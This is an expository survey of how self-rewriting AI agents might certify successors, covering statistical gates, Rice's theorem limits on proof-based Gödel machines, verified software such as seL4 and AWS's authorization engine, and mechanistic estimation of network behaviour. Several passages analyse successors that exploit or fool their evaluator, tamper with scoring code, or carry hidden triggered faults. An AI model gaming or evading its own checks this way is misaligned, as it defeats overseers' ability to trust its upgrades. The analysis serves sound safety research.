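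The capacity of a set of rules is the number of examples it can fit however they are labelled. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough examples if and only if the set of all rules it could reach by rewriting itself has a capacity below some fixed limit. They propose accepting a successor only if it beats the incumbent by a set margin on separate validation data and its capacity stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

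In one model, an agent rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite immediately raises its utility. This does not prevent harmful rewrites, because utility may measure only how well the agent fits a finite set of examples. A proof that a rewrite improves the wrong quantity can therefore do as much harm as a misleading test.

The theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible source of data. An agent whose capacity grows without limit loses that guarantee, but it may still learn well from the data it encounters. The cap on capacity is also harder to apply to a coding agent than to polynomials, because it is unclear how to measure the capacity a new tool adds.

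### Certificates for coding agents

A self-rewrite that repairs some failures may break tasks that the agent used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how much of this an agent can tolerate. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the overall gain that comes from tasks it fails, and D the average size of the change on tasks it solves. Then:

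overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

If the incumbent fails 40% of its tasks and the successor solves a quarter of those, L is 0.10. If scores on the other 60% change by 0.05 on average, the overall gain is at least 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07, even if every change is a loss. Cai and colleagues' gate sets a minimum for L and a maximum for D, and accepts a successor only if these limits guarantee a gain after allowing for sampling error.

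This gate cannot certify improvements to an agent that is already very good. If the maximum for D is 0.05 and the incumbent solves more than about 95% of its tasks, the gate will reject even a successor that solves all the rest and breaks nothing, because it allows for the full permitted loss. A second version measures each successor's actual losses and can accept such a successor. But any reliable gate needs more evidence as the score approaches 100%. In the worst case, halving the gap between the score and 100% at least doubles the number of runs needed.

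Cai and colleagues' experiment with DS-1000, a set of data science problems in Python, missed improvements mainly because its tests were small. They generated 288 modifications to a coding agent and tested them on 48 problems at a time. Only two passed. When they measured the modifications again on other problems, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them. These percentages are uncertain, but in one case further runs confirmed that the test had rejected a real improvement. That modification had a measured gain of 0.146 on failed tasks, but the lower limit of the estimate was 0.038, below the required 0.05.

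*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts Wu and colleagues' gate for a coding agent called SEA. The full system, which also writes its own tests for each bug, raised the number of bugs solved from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. But these runs left out the gate for changes to the harness because it took too long, so they don't test whether the gate works. Sengupta also ran each experiment only once.

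One of his smaller observations is a better argument for testing, because it shows an obvious repair failing when it was tried. Many of the agent's edits failed to apply, apparently because it had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changes in a bug report. SEA tried removing the signs from 34 failed edits, but this fixed none of them, since most targeted code that an earlier edit had already replaced.

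Sengupta and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) both find that changing the harness cannot take an agent beyond what its language model can do. A gate can pick the model's better answers more often, but it has no good answer to pick if the model never produces one.

### Beyond the certified score

A correct certificate covers much less than Schmidhuber's target theorem. It compares the average scores of two fixed programs on a stated set of tasks, but not what would happen after adopting each one. Cai and colleagues construct a case where an agent makes a certified improvement and then cannot produce another acceptable successor. If the improvement raises the score from 60% to 65%, but the old program would have reached 80% after a few more rewrites, the agent has chosen badly even though its test was correct. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's records of descendants address this problem, but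 they do not limit the probability of error.

Adopting a successor can also change the tasks the agent receives. If a coding agent becomes good at fixing small bugs, its users may start to send it large ones, which the certificate does not cover. Sengupta's gate subtracts an allowance for this kind of shift, but the size of the allowance depends on how strongly the agent affects its own tasks, which somebody has to know beforehand. He does not prove that the combined system is safe. He notes, reasonably, that when a theorem's assumptions fail, the guarantee is lost but the conclusion may still hold, so the agent may still improve.

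Changes to the verifier, the part of the program that runs the tests and decides whether to accept a candidate, are harder still. Wu and colleagues forbid candidates to alter the verifier and require a separate argument for any new version. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the rules of its own archive. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators, but judges them by examples and scoring code it cannot change.

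Suppose an agent wants a verifier that runs twice as fast. It could compare the old and new versions on 10,000 past decisions and find that they always agree. But the agent will use the new verifier on successors it hasn't written yet, and its search may find one that exploits a flaw that the 10,000 cases didn't reveal. An agent that relies on proofs similarly struggles to trust what a successor will later prove. These test-based systems avoid this problem only by preventing the program from rewriting part of itself.

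## How many real improvements a demand for proof rejects

An agent that demands proof rejects every real improvement that it can't prove. Such improvements must exist, and a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 helps explain why. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop (the halting problem), and Rice proved that the same is true of almost every question about what a program computes.

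### Rice's theorem

The University of Basel's *Rice's Theorem* (2024), a set of lecture slides, states informally that every non-trivial question about what a program computes is undecidable, which means that no single method answers it correctly for all programs. According to Arbital's *Rice's Theorem*, an online reference article, "non-trivial" excludes only properties that every function has or that none has. "Outputs 1 when given the input 0" is non-trivial, because some programs do this and others don't.

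If a method could detect whether any given program outputs 1, it could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program h, we can write a new program that first runs h and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 exactly when h stops, so the method would tell us whether h stops. The same argument works for other properties, with a different behaviour in place of "outputs 1".

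To apply the theorem to self-rewrites, we fix an incumbent. Scoring higher than the incumbent is then a property of the successor. This property is non-trivial if at least one program has it, since the incumbent does not. If the score also depends only on what the successor outputs, no gate can correctly determine for every successor whether it scores higher.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a way to use any gate's code to build a successor that the gate classifies incorrectly. They have also written their three main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

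### A successor that does the opposite

The recipe uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The incumbent, p, stops and outputs 0, so it scores 0. Let V be any gate that always stops and gives a verdict. The successor, q, does the following when it receives the input 0:

1. It runs V to find out whether V accepts q as a replacement for p.
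2. If V accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If V rejects q, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets q refer to its own code in the first step, and q always finishes because V does. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores higher than p, so V has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. Therefore, no gate that always stops can be both sound and complete.

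A sound gate must reject its own q, so it misses a real improvement. Anyone can confirm that q is an improvement by running it, which takes only slightly longer than running the gate. An engineer could add an exception so that the gate accepts q, but the recipe would then produce a new successor that the changed gate wrongly rejects. A sound gate that always stops must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, the engineer could add them all as exceptions and get a sound gate that misses none, which the recipe rules out.

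Suppose V searches for a proof that the successor is better, and rejects the successor if it finds none within a million steps. The formal system can prove that this gate's q is an improvement, because a complete record of q's run is a proof. But the run includes the million steps of searching, so V reaches its limit before it could write out the record. Anyone who trusts the formal system to be consistent can use a shorter argument. A consistent system can't prove that q is better if q will output 0, so V must reject q, and q must output 1. V can't use this argument, because a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

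The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one program can score higher than another. The average reward over a fixed number of steps in a random environment is one such score. The successor behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

Moser and colleagues regard q as the formal counterpart of a proposer that exploits its evaluator. Real proposers rarely contain a copy of the gate, but they may learn to predict its verdicts from past ones or from a reviewer's comments. An advantage of requiring proof is that, if the formal system is sound, a hostile proposer can make the gate miss improvements or waste time but can't get a harmful successor past it.

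### Searching, flipping coins and keeping the gate secret

It may be enough for an agent to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any, without judging every successor. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can do this reliably for every list, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

The proof uses a list whose first entry is a new successor, q, and whose other entries are all copies of the incumbent. Program q runs the search program on this list and outputs 0 if the search chooses q, and 1 otherwise. If the search chooses q, it has chosen a program that is no better than the incumbent. If the search chooses a copy of the incumbent or reports no improvement, then q outputs 1 and was the improvement the search should have found.

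A gate might instead flip coins and give the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. If it flips ten coins, a machine can run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails and take the majority verdict. At least two-thirds of the sequences give the right verdict, so the majority is always right. The machine would then be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, which the first theorem rules out. Wu and colleagues' statistical certificate does not conflict with this result, because it limits only the risk of accepting a successor that is no better, and it may miss real improvements.

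Keeping the gate's code secret may prevent a proposer from building q, but q still exists, so the gate lacks the guarantee. A gate that stores earlier cases has a different q for each state of its memory. Dividing the work among several programs doesn't help, because one program can simulate them all. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, but this doesn't show that the person would judge better.

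### Why proofs leave some improvements out

Moser and colleagues also consider a gate that accepts a successor only if it comes with a proof that it scores higher than the incumbent. They classify the Gödel machine as a design of this kind. The gate always stops, because it only has to check a finite proof, and it is sound if its formal system is. Someone else can find the proof, and the search can take years, but the gate still rejects infinitely many improvements.

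A machine can list all the provable improvements but not all the true ones. It generates every possible proof in order of length, checks each, and records a pair of programs whenever a valid proof ends with the statement that one scores higher than the other. The list never ends, but every provable improvement eventually appears on it.

Suppose a machine could list all the true improvements. Let g be a program that outputs 1 immediately. Replacing p with g is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1. We could then find out whether any given p outputs 1 by running it alongside the listing machine until either p outputs 1 or the pair "p, then g" appears on the list. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide this for every p, so no machine can list all the true improvements. A machine can list all the provable ones, so that list must leave out some true ones. It must leave out infinitely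 many, because if only finitely many were missing, we could complete the list by adding them by hand.

In this argument, the agent can easily judge the successor, g, but not the incumbent. Suppose g outputs 1 in one step, while the incumbent searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the incumbent searches forever and scores 0, so replacing it with g is a real improvement. But proving that it is an improvement requires proving the conjecture. If the conjecture is true but the agent's axioms are too weak to prove it, the agent will never accept g.

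If the agent knows that its incumbent scores 0, a demand for proof rules out no improvements on this simple score. Every better successor outputs 1 after some finite time, and the record of its run is a proof, though the agent may have to wait a long time for it.

Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which only requires the successor to be no worse, also removes the difficulty in the Goldbach example, because g gets the highest possible score, 1, and so can't be worse than any incumbent. But the relaxed version doesn't help with every score. Suppose there are two tasks, and the incumbent starts a search on each that never ends. A successor solves one task and fails the other, so it scores 1 to the incumbent's 0. To prove even that the successor is no worse, the agent has to prove that at least one of the incumbent's searches will never succeed.

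### Whether these cases are pathological

Schmidhuber mentioned Rice's theorem in 2009 when he described the limits of his machine, but he called the cases in which the machine can never prove a target theorem "pathological". He also cited Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another computes it in, say, half the time on all but finitely many inputs.

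It is fair to call q "pathological", since it does nothing except contradict a gate. The word fits less well for an incumbent that may search forever, because programmers often write loops without knowing when they will end. An agent with such a loop in its code may be unable to prove how poorly it is performing.

A defender of the Gödel machine could also point out that Rice's theorem concerns only what a program computes, not how quickly. A successor that gives the same answers in less time may be exactly the improvement the agent needs.

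But a question about speed can also be undecidable if it covers infinitely many inputs. For example, no method can always determine whether a program's running time grows no faster than the square of its input's length, n. For any program h, we can write a new program that runs h for n steps and then, if h has stopped, idles for n³ steps. If h never stops, the new program stays within the limit. If h does stop, the new program exceeds the limit on all long enough inputs. A method that could always tell whether the new program stays within the limit would therefore solve the halting problem.

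### What a finite life changes

The defender's better argument is that an agent with a finite life will face only finitely many events. If the agent has 100,000 steps left, it doesn't matter whether a program would stop after a billion. Blum's theorem is also less of a problem, because the speedup may appear only on inputs too large for the agent ever to encounter.

This does answer the objection that a proof may not exist, at least for an agent with a complete and accurate description of a predictable world. The agent's remaining life is then a finite computation. If switching is better, writing out both futures step by step and comparing their total rewards would prove the target theorem. A proof may still not exist if the agent's axioms leave out part of the world. For example, a delivery robot with no information about two roads can't prove which is faster, however short its life.

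Even with complete axioms, writing out what would happen under both the current program and its successor takes longer than running one of them, and the agent wanted a proof so that it wouldn't have to run the successor first. The computer scientist John McCarthy described a finite version of Turing's result on the halting problem, in which a machine can always determine whether a program will stop within n steps, but not always in much less than n steps.

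To see why, suppose a predictor never needed more than n/10 steps. We could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, which makes the prediction wrong either way. If the prediction is that the program will stop within n steps, the program keeps running past the limit. If the prediction is that it won't, the program stops at once, well before the limit, because the predictor used at most n/10 steps.

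So even for a finite life, no gate can be correct about every successor and always much faster than a trial. Fast proofs are still possible in particular cases. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time may take a billion steps, but anyone who knows the formula for the sum can work out the result in a moment.

### Guarantees with a time limit

Moser and colleagues' third theorem describes a procedure an agent can use if it limits the running time of each program, the number of proposals, and the time spent generating each proposal. The agent measures the incumbent's score, then generates the proposals one by one and runs each up to the time limit. It adopts the first that scores higher than the incumbent within that time, and keeps the incumbent if none does.

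This procedure always stops and accepts only successors that raise the bounded score, which is the score a program achieves within the time limit. If the generator produces all its proposals in time and at least one raises the bounded score, the procedure finds one that does. The agent may recalculate the limits for each incumbent, as long as it sets them before starting.

Suppose an agent has 100,000 steps left, allows 1,000 steps for each run, and considers 50 proposals that each take 100 steps to generate. The procedure could take 1,000 + 50 × (100 + 1,000) = 56,000 steps, more than half the agent's remaining life, even if simulating a program is no slower than running it. If the bounded score must cover all 100,000 steps, measuring the incumbent alone may use up that remaining life. A finite life makes a sound and complete gate possible, but applying this gate means running the successors.

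The successor that does the opposite can't defeat this procedure, because it would have to run the whole procedure inside itself, and that takes longer than the time limit for a single program. It would run out of time and get a bounded score of 0, so rejecting it would be correct. Without the limit, it would finish and output 1, so it is still an improvement by the original score, which the gate no longer uses.

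If the world involves chance, the agent also has to average over every possible outcome. Moser and colleagues prove that it can do this exactly if it has finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a cap on computing time per step, and known, rational probabilities and rewards. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations per step, there are about a billion histories after 30 steps and about 2 × 10^90 after 300. If the probabilities or rewards can be irrational, the agent can't always determine whether two scores are equal, so it may have to require a minimum gain.

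Guarantees about the bounded score can also lead an agent to accept a series of harmful upgrades, like the ten-task series that gained speed and lost slow abilities. The smallest case with two upgrades has four tasks:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After one upgrade | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
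| After two upgrades | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A gate that is complete for the bounded score must accept both upgrades, because each one raises that score. This guarantee therefore makes the agent lose half its true score. A longer series of upgrades with more tasks also ends with the agent losing half.

A gate that required a proof about the true score would reject both upgrades. The original program idles for slightly longer than the limit and then outputs 1. Its code is enough to prove in a few lines that it solves all four tasks, without waiting for it to finish. Proof works better than exhaustive testing here because the program answers after the test has ended, and the code makes that answer easy to predict. This is an advantage only if late answers are useful. For a robot that has to brake within a second, the bounded score is the true one, and both upgrades are improvements.

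### How much the agent loses

Moser and colleagues say that their first two theorems concern the worst case and do not imply that self-improvement is impossible. The theorems rule out a method that always stops and judges every successor correctly, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular successor will perform better.

These results show that a demand for proof rejects infinitely many real improvements, but those may be a tiny share of the total or nearly all of it. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only ten of them are among the first billion whole numbers. The count also treats trivial variants of a program as different successors. Adding one instruction that does nothing, then two, then three, produces endlessly many programs that all do the same work.

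An agent loses nothing by rejecting an improvement if it can prove that another successor is just as good. Suppose a robot could speed up its route planner with either of two equally fast sorting routines, but can prove only that the simpler one works. It loses nothing by rejecting the other. Moser and colleagues' theorem about search shows that such an alternative won't always be available, but its proof uses a list in which every proposal except one is a copy of the incumbent. A programmer whose successors must be proved better before they run would instead choose designs that are easy to prove correct.

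The improvements an agent can't prove may be the most valuable. For example, there may be a short proof that a new subroutine runs twice as fast, but no proof that a new way of planning would bring far more reward, because that depends on facts about the world that the axioms leave out. The theorems don't establish whether unprovable improvements are usually more valuable than provable ones.

Measuring how many real improvements a demand for proof rejects would take an experiment. Researchers could collect successors that a real agent proposes for itself and estimate the value of each with much longer trials than the agent could run. They could then give a proof searcher a fixed amount of time on each successor and record which ones it proves to be improvements. Suppose 40 of 200 proposals are real improvements, worth 1,000 points in total, and the searcher proves 10 of them. It has missed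 75% of the improvements, but it has missed only 10% of their value if those 10 are worth 900 points, and 95% if they are worth 50.

The result would depend on the task. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with areas under curves, the true value of every change is known, but there are only 36 curves. A machine could prove which setting is best by calculating all the answers, so a demand for proof would reject no real improvements. A more informative task would have too many possible inputs to check one by one, and the proposals would have to come from a generator that was not designed to trick the gate or to suit it.

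Researchers would also need to find out why the searcher failed. If ten times as much searching raised the number of proofs from 10 to 30, the main obstacle would be time. If it raised the number only to 11, the axioms might be too weak, and the researchers could add some and try again. Finally, they would have to compare agents over whole lifetimes, with one group requiring proofs, another relying on trials and a third never changing, because an agent that rejects a good successor may accept a better one later, and the longer it searches for proofs, the less time it has to benefit from the improvements it finds.

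## What can be proved about real programs in real surroundings

Engineers have proved useful facts about several large programs that people rely on. They did this to make the software safer or easier to change, but an agent that required proof before rewriting itself would have to do similar work. The work gets harder when a claim depends on learned behaviour or the outside world as well as the code.

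### The same answers in less time

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and often rearranges the code to run faster. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. One example is CompCert, which Klein (2016) lists among several verified programs in slides on proof engineering. A self-modifying agent could use such a compiler to speed up its code without a new proof each time, because the existing proof covers every program the compiler accepts. The agent would still have to prove or measure how much time the new version saves, since it could do the same thing as the old one but run more slowly.

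Klein also lists Candle, a theorem prover with a verified implementation. An agent could therefore replace its proof checker with one that provably follows the rules of the formal system. The Löbian obstacle would remain, because the agent would still need a reason to believe that everything provable by those rules is true.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has replaced a running program with a faster, verified one. Its authorization engine decides whether each request to read or change a customer's data complies with that customer's policies, and it handles a billion requests a second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how they built a new engine over four years:

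1. They studied the old engine's code and documentation and wrote a formal specification, which defines the right answer to every request without regard to speed.
2. They wrote a fast engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it always gives the specified answer.
3. They translated this engine into Java, the language of the old one, using a compiler they had built for the purpose.
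4. They ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared the answers.

The new engine went into service in 2024 and makes decisions three times as fast as the old one. Its 2,751 lines of Dafny code needed 11,570 lines of specification and proof, plus 1,557 lines describing how Java's standard libraries behave. The proofs treat those descriptions as axioms.

The proof connects the new engine to the specification, but nobody proved that the old engine matched the specification. The old code used features of Java that verification tools handled badly, so the team relied on tests instead. The tests found cases where the specification differed from the old engine, and the team tried eight versions on real traffic before one agreed with the old engine on all 10^15 samples. If those samples were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 requests in 10^15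 get a different answer. At a billion requests a second, that limit still allows a disagreement about every four days.

The AWS team also measured the gain in speed instead of proving it. The agent considering a successor with a shorter cycle had to prove both that the successor would give the same answers and that it would be faster, whereas AWS proved only part of the first claim.

Later upgrades should be easier to prove. The specification allows only one answer to each request, so any two engines proven to satisfy it must give the same answers. The team can now prove that an optimised version matches the current one in this way, and Chakarov and colleagues report that they have already made changes quickly and confidently. An agent would have the same advantage if its designers wrote the first incumbent with proofs in mind.

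Automatic provers can also be brittle. A change that seems irrelevant may cause a prover to fail on a proof it used to complete. The AWS engineers could reorganise their code when this happened, but an agent with a strict time limit for each proof might reject a good successor just because of the order of two lines.

### A property that always holds

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and which parts of memory each program may use. The seL4 kernel comes with a proof that its code always follows a formal specification. According to seL4's website, the proof rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory.

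According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the system. People wrote the proof's 200,000 lines by hand, and a machine checked them. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines, though this includes research and tools that later projects could reuse.

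The seL4 proof has more than 20 lines for each line of C, whereas the AWS engine needed about five lines of specification and proof for each line of code. The programs are too different to compare directly, but Dafny's automatic solvers did much of the proving at AWS. In 2016, Klein wrote that this kind of verification was too expensive for ordinary software, with projects taking several person-years or even decades.

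A proof like this is useful to a self-modifying agent because it holds however long the program runs. For example, a verified kernel could stop a successor from overwriting the incumbent or the scoring code during a trial, provided somebody had set the access rights correctly. Clean trials, however many, couldn't give the same assurance against a successor that looks for a way around the restrictions. But the kernel would then be another part of the software the agent couldn't replace without a new proof.

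The seL4 website warns that the proof's assumptions must hold and that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover. A kernel can follow its specification while a delivery program running on it sends every parcel to the wrong address. The proof also covers only one kernel, so it can't establish that a successor is better unless the only criterion is whether the proved property holds.

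### How often a learned model is right

A programmer can usually explain what each part of a kernel is for. But a neural network computes with learned numbers called weights, and even its developers may not know why those weights work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate such a network is by first working out how it reaches its answers.

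Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates a model's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for a particular model. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs, including the three below.

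| Method | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers and assume the worst about the rest | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs rely on how the models work. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design must get an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Using this result makes the proof about four million times shorter, but it also lowers the guaranteed accuracy, because an input counts as wrong if the model fails on any of its simpler inputs, even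 if the model gets the original right.

Shortening the proof further means approximating parts of the network and assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Because the network multiplies several tables of weights together, the proof may then have to allow for an enormous error in the result, even if the error in each table is small. In one attempt, the allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable explanation for why such errors stay small.

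A loose guarantee may be enough to show that a model is fairly accurate but not that it is better than another. Suppose the incumbent is right on exactly 97% of inputs and the successor on 99.92%. Both short proofs guarantee less than 97%, so neither shows an improvement. Running the successor on every input would prove the improvement, but that is a complete trial. A test on 15,000 random inputs would take about a thousandth as much computation and would very probably show the improvement, because it gives a lower limit on accuracy, with 95% confidence, about one percentage point below the measured score. If the incumbent were right on only 90% of inputs, the proof with 34 million operations would be enough and would take less computation than the test.

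These figures don't include the researchers' work in finding out how the models operate. They can reuse that work for many models, since the general argument applies to any weights in a network of the same design. They applied the same proof methods to all 151 models and checked the methods on 604 others that handled inputs of various lengths. An agent that retrained itself without changing its design could reuse the argument and repeat only the calculation.

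Other researchers have since used the method mainly to compare explanations of networks. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a better explanation leads to a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

### Estimating a score without running the program

A proof has to cover the worst way that errors might combine, even if they usually cancel out, while an estimate can assume that they behave as usual unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is trying to turn such estimates into an alternative to testing. The estimates aren't strict proofs, but this work is the closest existing test of whether reasoning about a neural network can take less computation than running it.

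Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Somebody who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10^−18, whereas just watching for the disaster would take around 10^18 samples to see it once.

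The group calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network instead of treating a few runs as representative. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs chosen from an enormous number, while a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Treating those inputs as representative would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would raise its estimate only by the tiny amount that the hundred inputs contribute to the average, unless it also included an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

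The group conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. The explanation would be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's length. An algorithm would have to be able to use it, but people wouldn't need to understand it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for some very simple networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network that passes numbers through a series of layers. Theirs had random weights and no training, and the inputs followed a known bell-shaped distribution. The method works as follows:

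1. It starts with the averages and variances of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each layer, it uses the weights to calculate how these statistics change. More expensive versions also track statistics that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.
3. After the last layer, it reports the average output, without having run the network on a single input.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions reduced the squared error to about a thousandth of what sampling achieved with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, they reduced it to between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The savings were smaller when measured in running time instead of operations, because a few operations that add little to the count take up most of the time.

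Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. But this result doesn't help much with deeper networks. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a 2026 contest with $100,000 in prizes, asked for better estimates on random eight-layer networks, and the organisers acknowledged that existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

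The results on rare events matter more for an agent that can't recover from a serious failure. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability below 1 in 5,695, sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing zero. The mechanistic method's typical error was below 30% for events about a hundred times rarer, at roughly 1 in 570,000. If the method worked for real successors, an agent could detect a fatal flaw that would be unlikely to appear in any trial of practical length, without the risk of triggering it.

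The result applies to random networks, but an agent would want a trained successor, and training makes the problem much harder. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the step to trained networks still missing. In the group's earlier experiments with small trained language models, described in *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the weights estimated the probabilities of rare events better than plain sampling but worse than more refined sampling.

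Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows that the difficulty appears in models far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters (learned weights). Its smallest model for finding the second-largest number in a list has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. The researchers worked out that it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal, and they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a model with 32 parameters that compares three numbers, their analysis only roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. For one with 432 parameters that compares ten, they had no method that matched it, and they said that finding one would be a major breakthrough.

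Wu, Lecomte and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that reasoning can match any other way of estimating a network's performance, given a record of how the network was trained or selected. They call this bold because it implies that someone could estimate, without playing a game, how often one chess program would beat another. If they are right, an agent could estimate, without a trial, how well a successor would do against it.

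Even if the conjecture is true, the agent still has to find the explanation. In the most practical version that the Alignment Research Center proposes, building the explanation may take as long as training the network. An agent that spent 10,000 steps training a successor might then need another 10,000 to explain it, which is more than the 8,440 steps of the trial in the earlier example. The explanation would be worthwhile mainly for rare events, or if the agent could use it to answer many questions.

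### A proof about an open environment

In all the work on neural networks above, the researchers chose the distribution of the inputs. A delivery robot doesn't know what inputs it will receive, and its own actions affect them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general approach to proofs in this setting, with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
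- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee may be either a proof that covers every case or a limit on the probability of harm. The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the possible dangers.

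Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this approach partly by pointing to the weaknesses of testing. If a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below about one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Somebody could also hide a fault that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

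In the example of the drivers, a proof will fail in the same way as the test if the world model assumes that drivers will keep behaving as they do now. Bridges are also an easier case for proof, because loads, wind and rust are simpler to describe than other people's reactions. A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so an engineer can question them one at a time, but they can't question assumptions about effects that nobody has thought of.

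Exaggerating the dangers in the world model is a partial answer. The earlier proof about a robot's battery failed in cold weather because it allowed for a loss of only 1% per action. If the world model allows for 3%, the robot must stop when its charge is below 8%, instead of 6%, to keep the 5% it needs. The robot gives up a little range, but the proof then also holds in the cold.

The same caution makes it harder to prove that one program is better than another. Suppose bad weather can slow any robot by up to 20%, so the incumbent delivers between 8 and 10 parcels an hour and the successor between 9.6 and 12. These ranges overlap, so a separate guarantee for each program would not show that the successor is better, even though it delivers 20% more in any given weather. The target theorem avoids this problem if the weather doesn't depend on the robot, because the proof can compare the programs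 in the same weather. But if drivers cut in front of the successor because it brakes sooner, the two programs will face different traffic, and the world model must predict the difference.

Assumptions about probability can fail in less obvious ways. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two independent safety components each fail at most once in n uses, both fail together at most once in n² uses. With n = 1,000, that is once in a million. But if the components are a camera and a laser scanner, thick fog may blind both. If they fail together once in 1,000 uses, a proof that assumes independence will understate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 1,000.

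The specification can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define formally, and suggest using several definitions or a probability distribution over them. The proof then depends less on any one definition, but all of them may omit the same kind of harm. A robot that never leaves its dock would also satisfy many safety specifications, so an agent would need other evidence that a safe successor performs better.

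### What better provers would change

An AI system that could instantly write a machine-checked proof whenever a reasonably short one exists would have removed much of the work on seL4, but less of the work at AWS. Chakarov and colleagues report that their effort was split evenly between three tasks: writing the specification, code and proofs; translating the code into Java; and testing. Instant proofs would have saved less than a third of that effort, and the team would still have needed real traffic to find the mistakes in its specification.

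For learned models, a better prover could try many more strategies than the 102 that Gross and colleagues devised, and it wouldn't need explanations that people can understand. It might find a tight guarantee where they found a loose one. But if a network's errors stay small only because of many unrelated details of its weights, there may be no proof much shorter than running the network on every input, however good the prover is.

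In an open environment, a better prover has no effect on whether the premises are true. An AI system might suggest a more accurate world model, but the agent would have to check that model against observations, which brings back many of the problems of testing.

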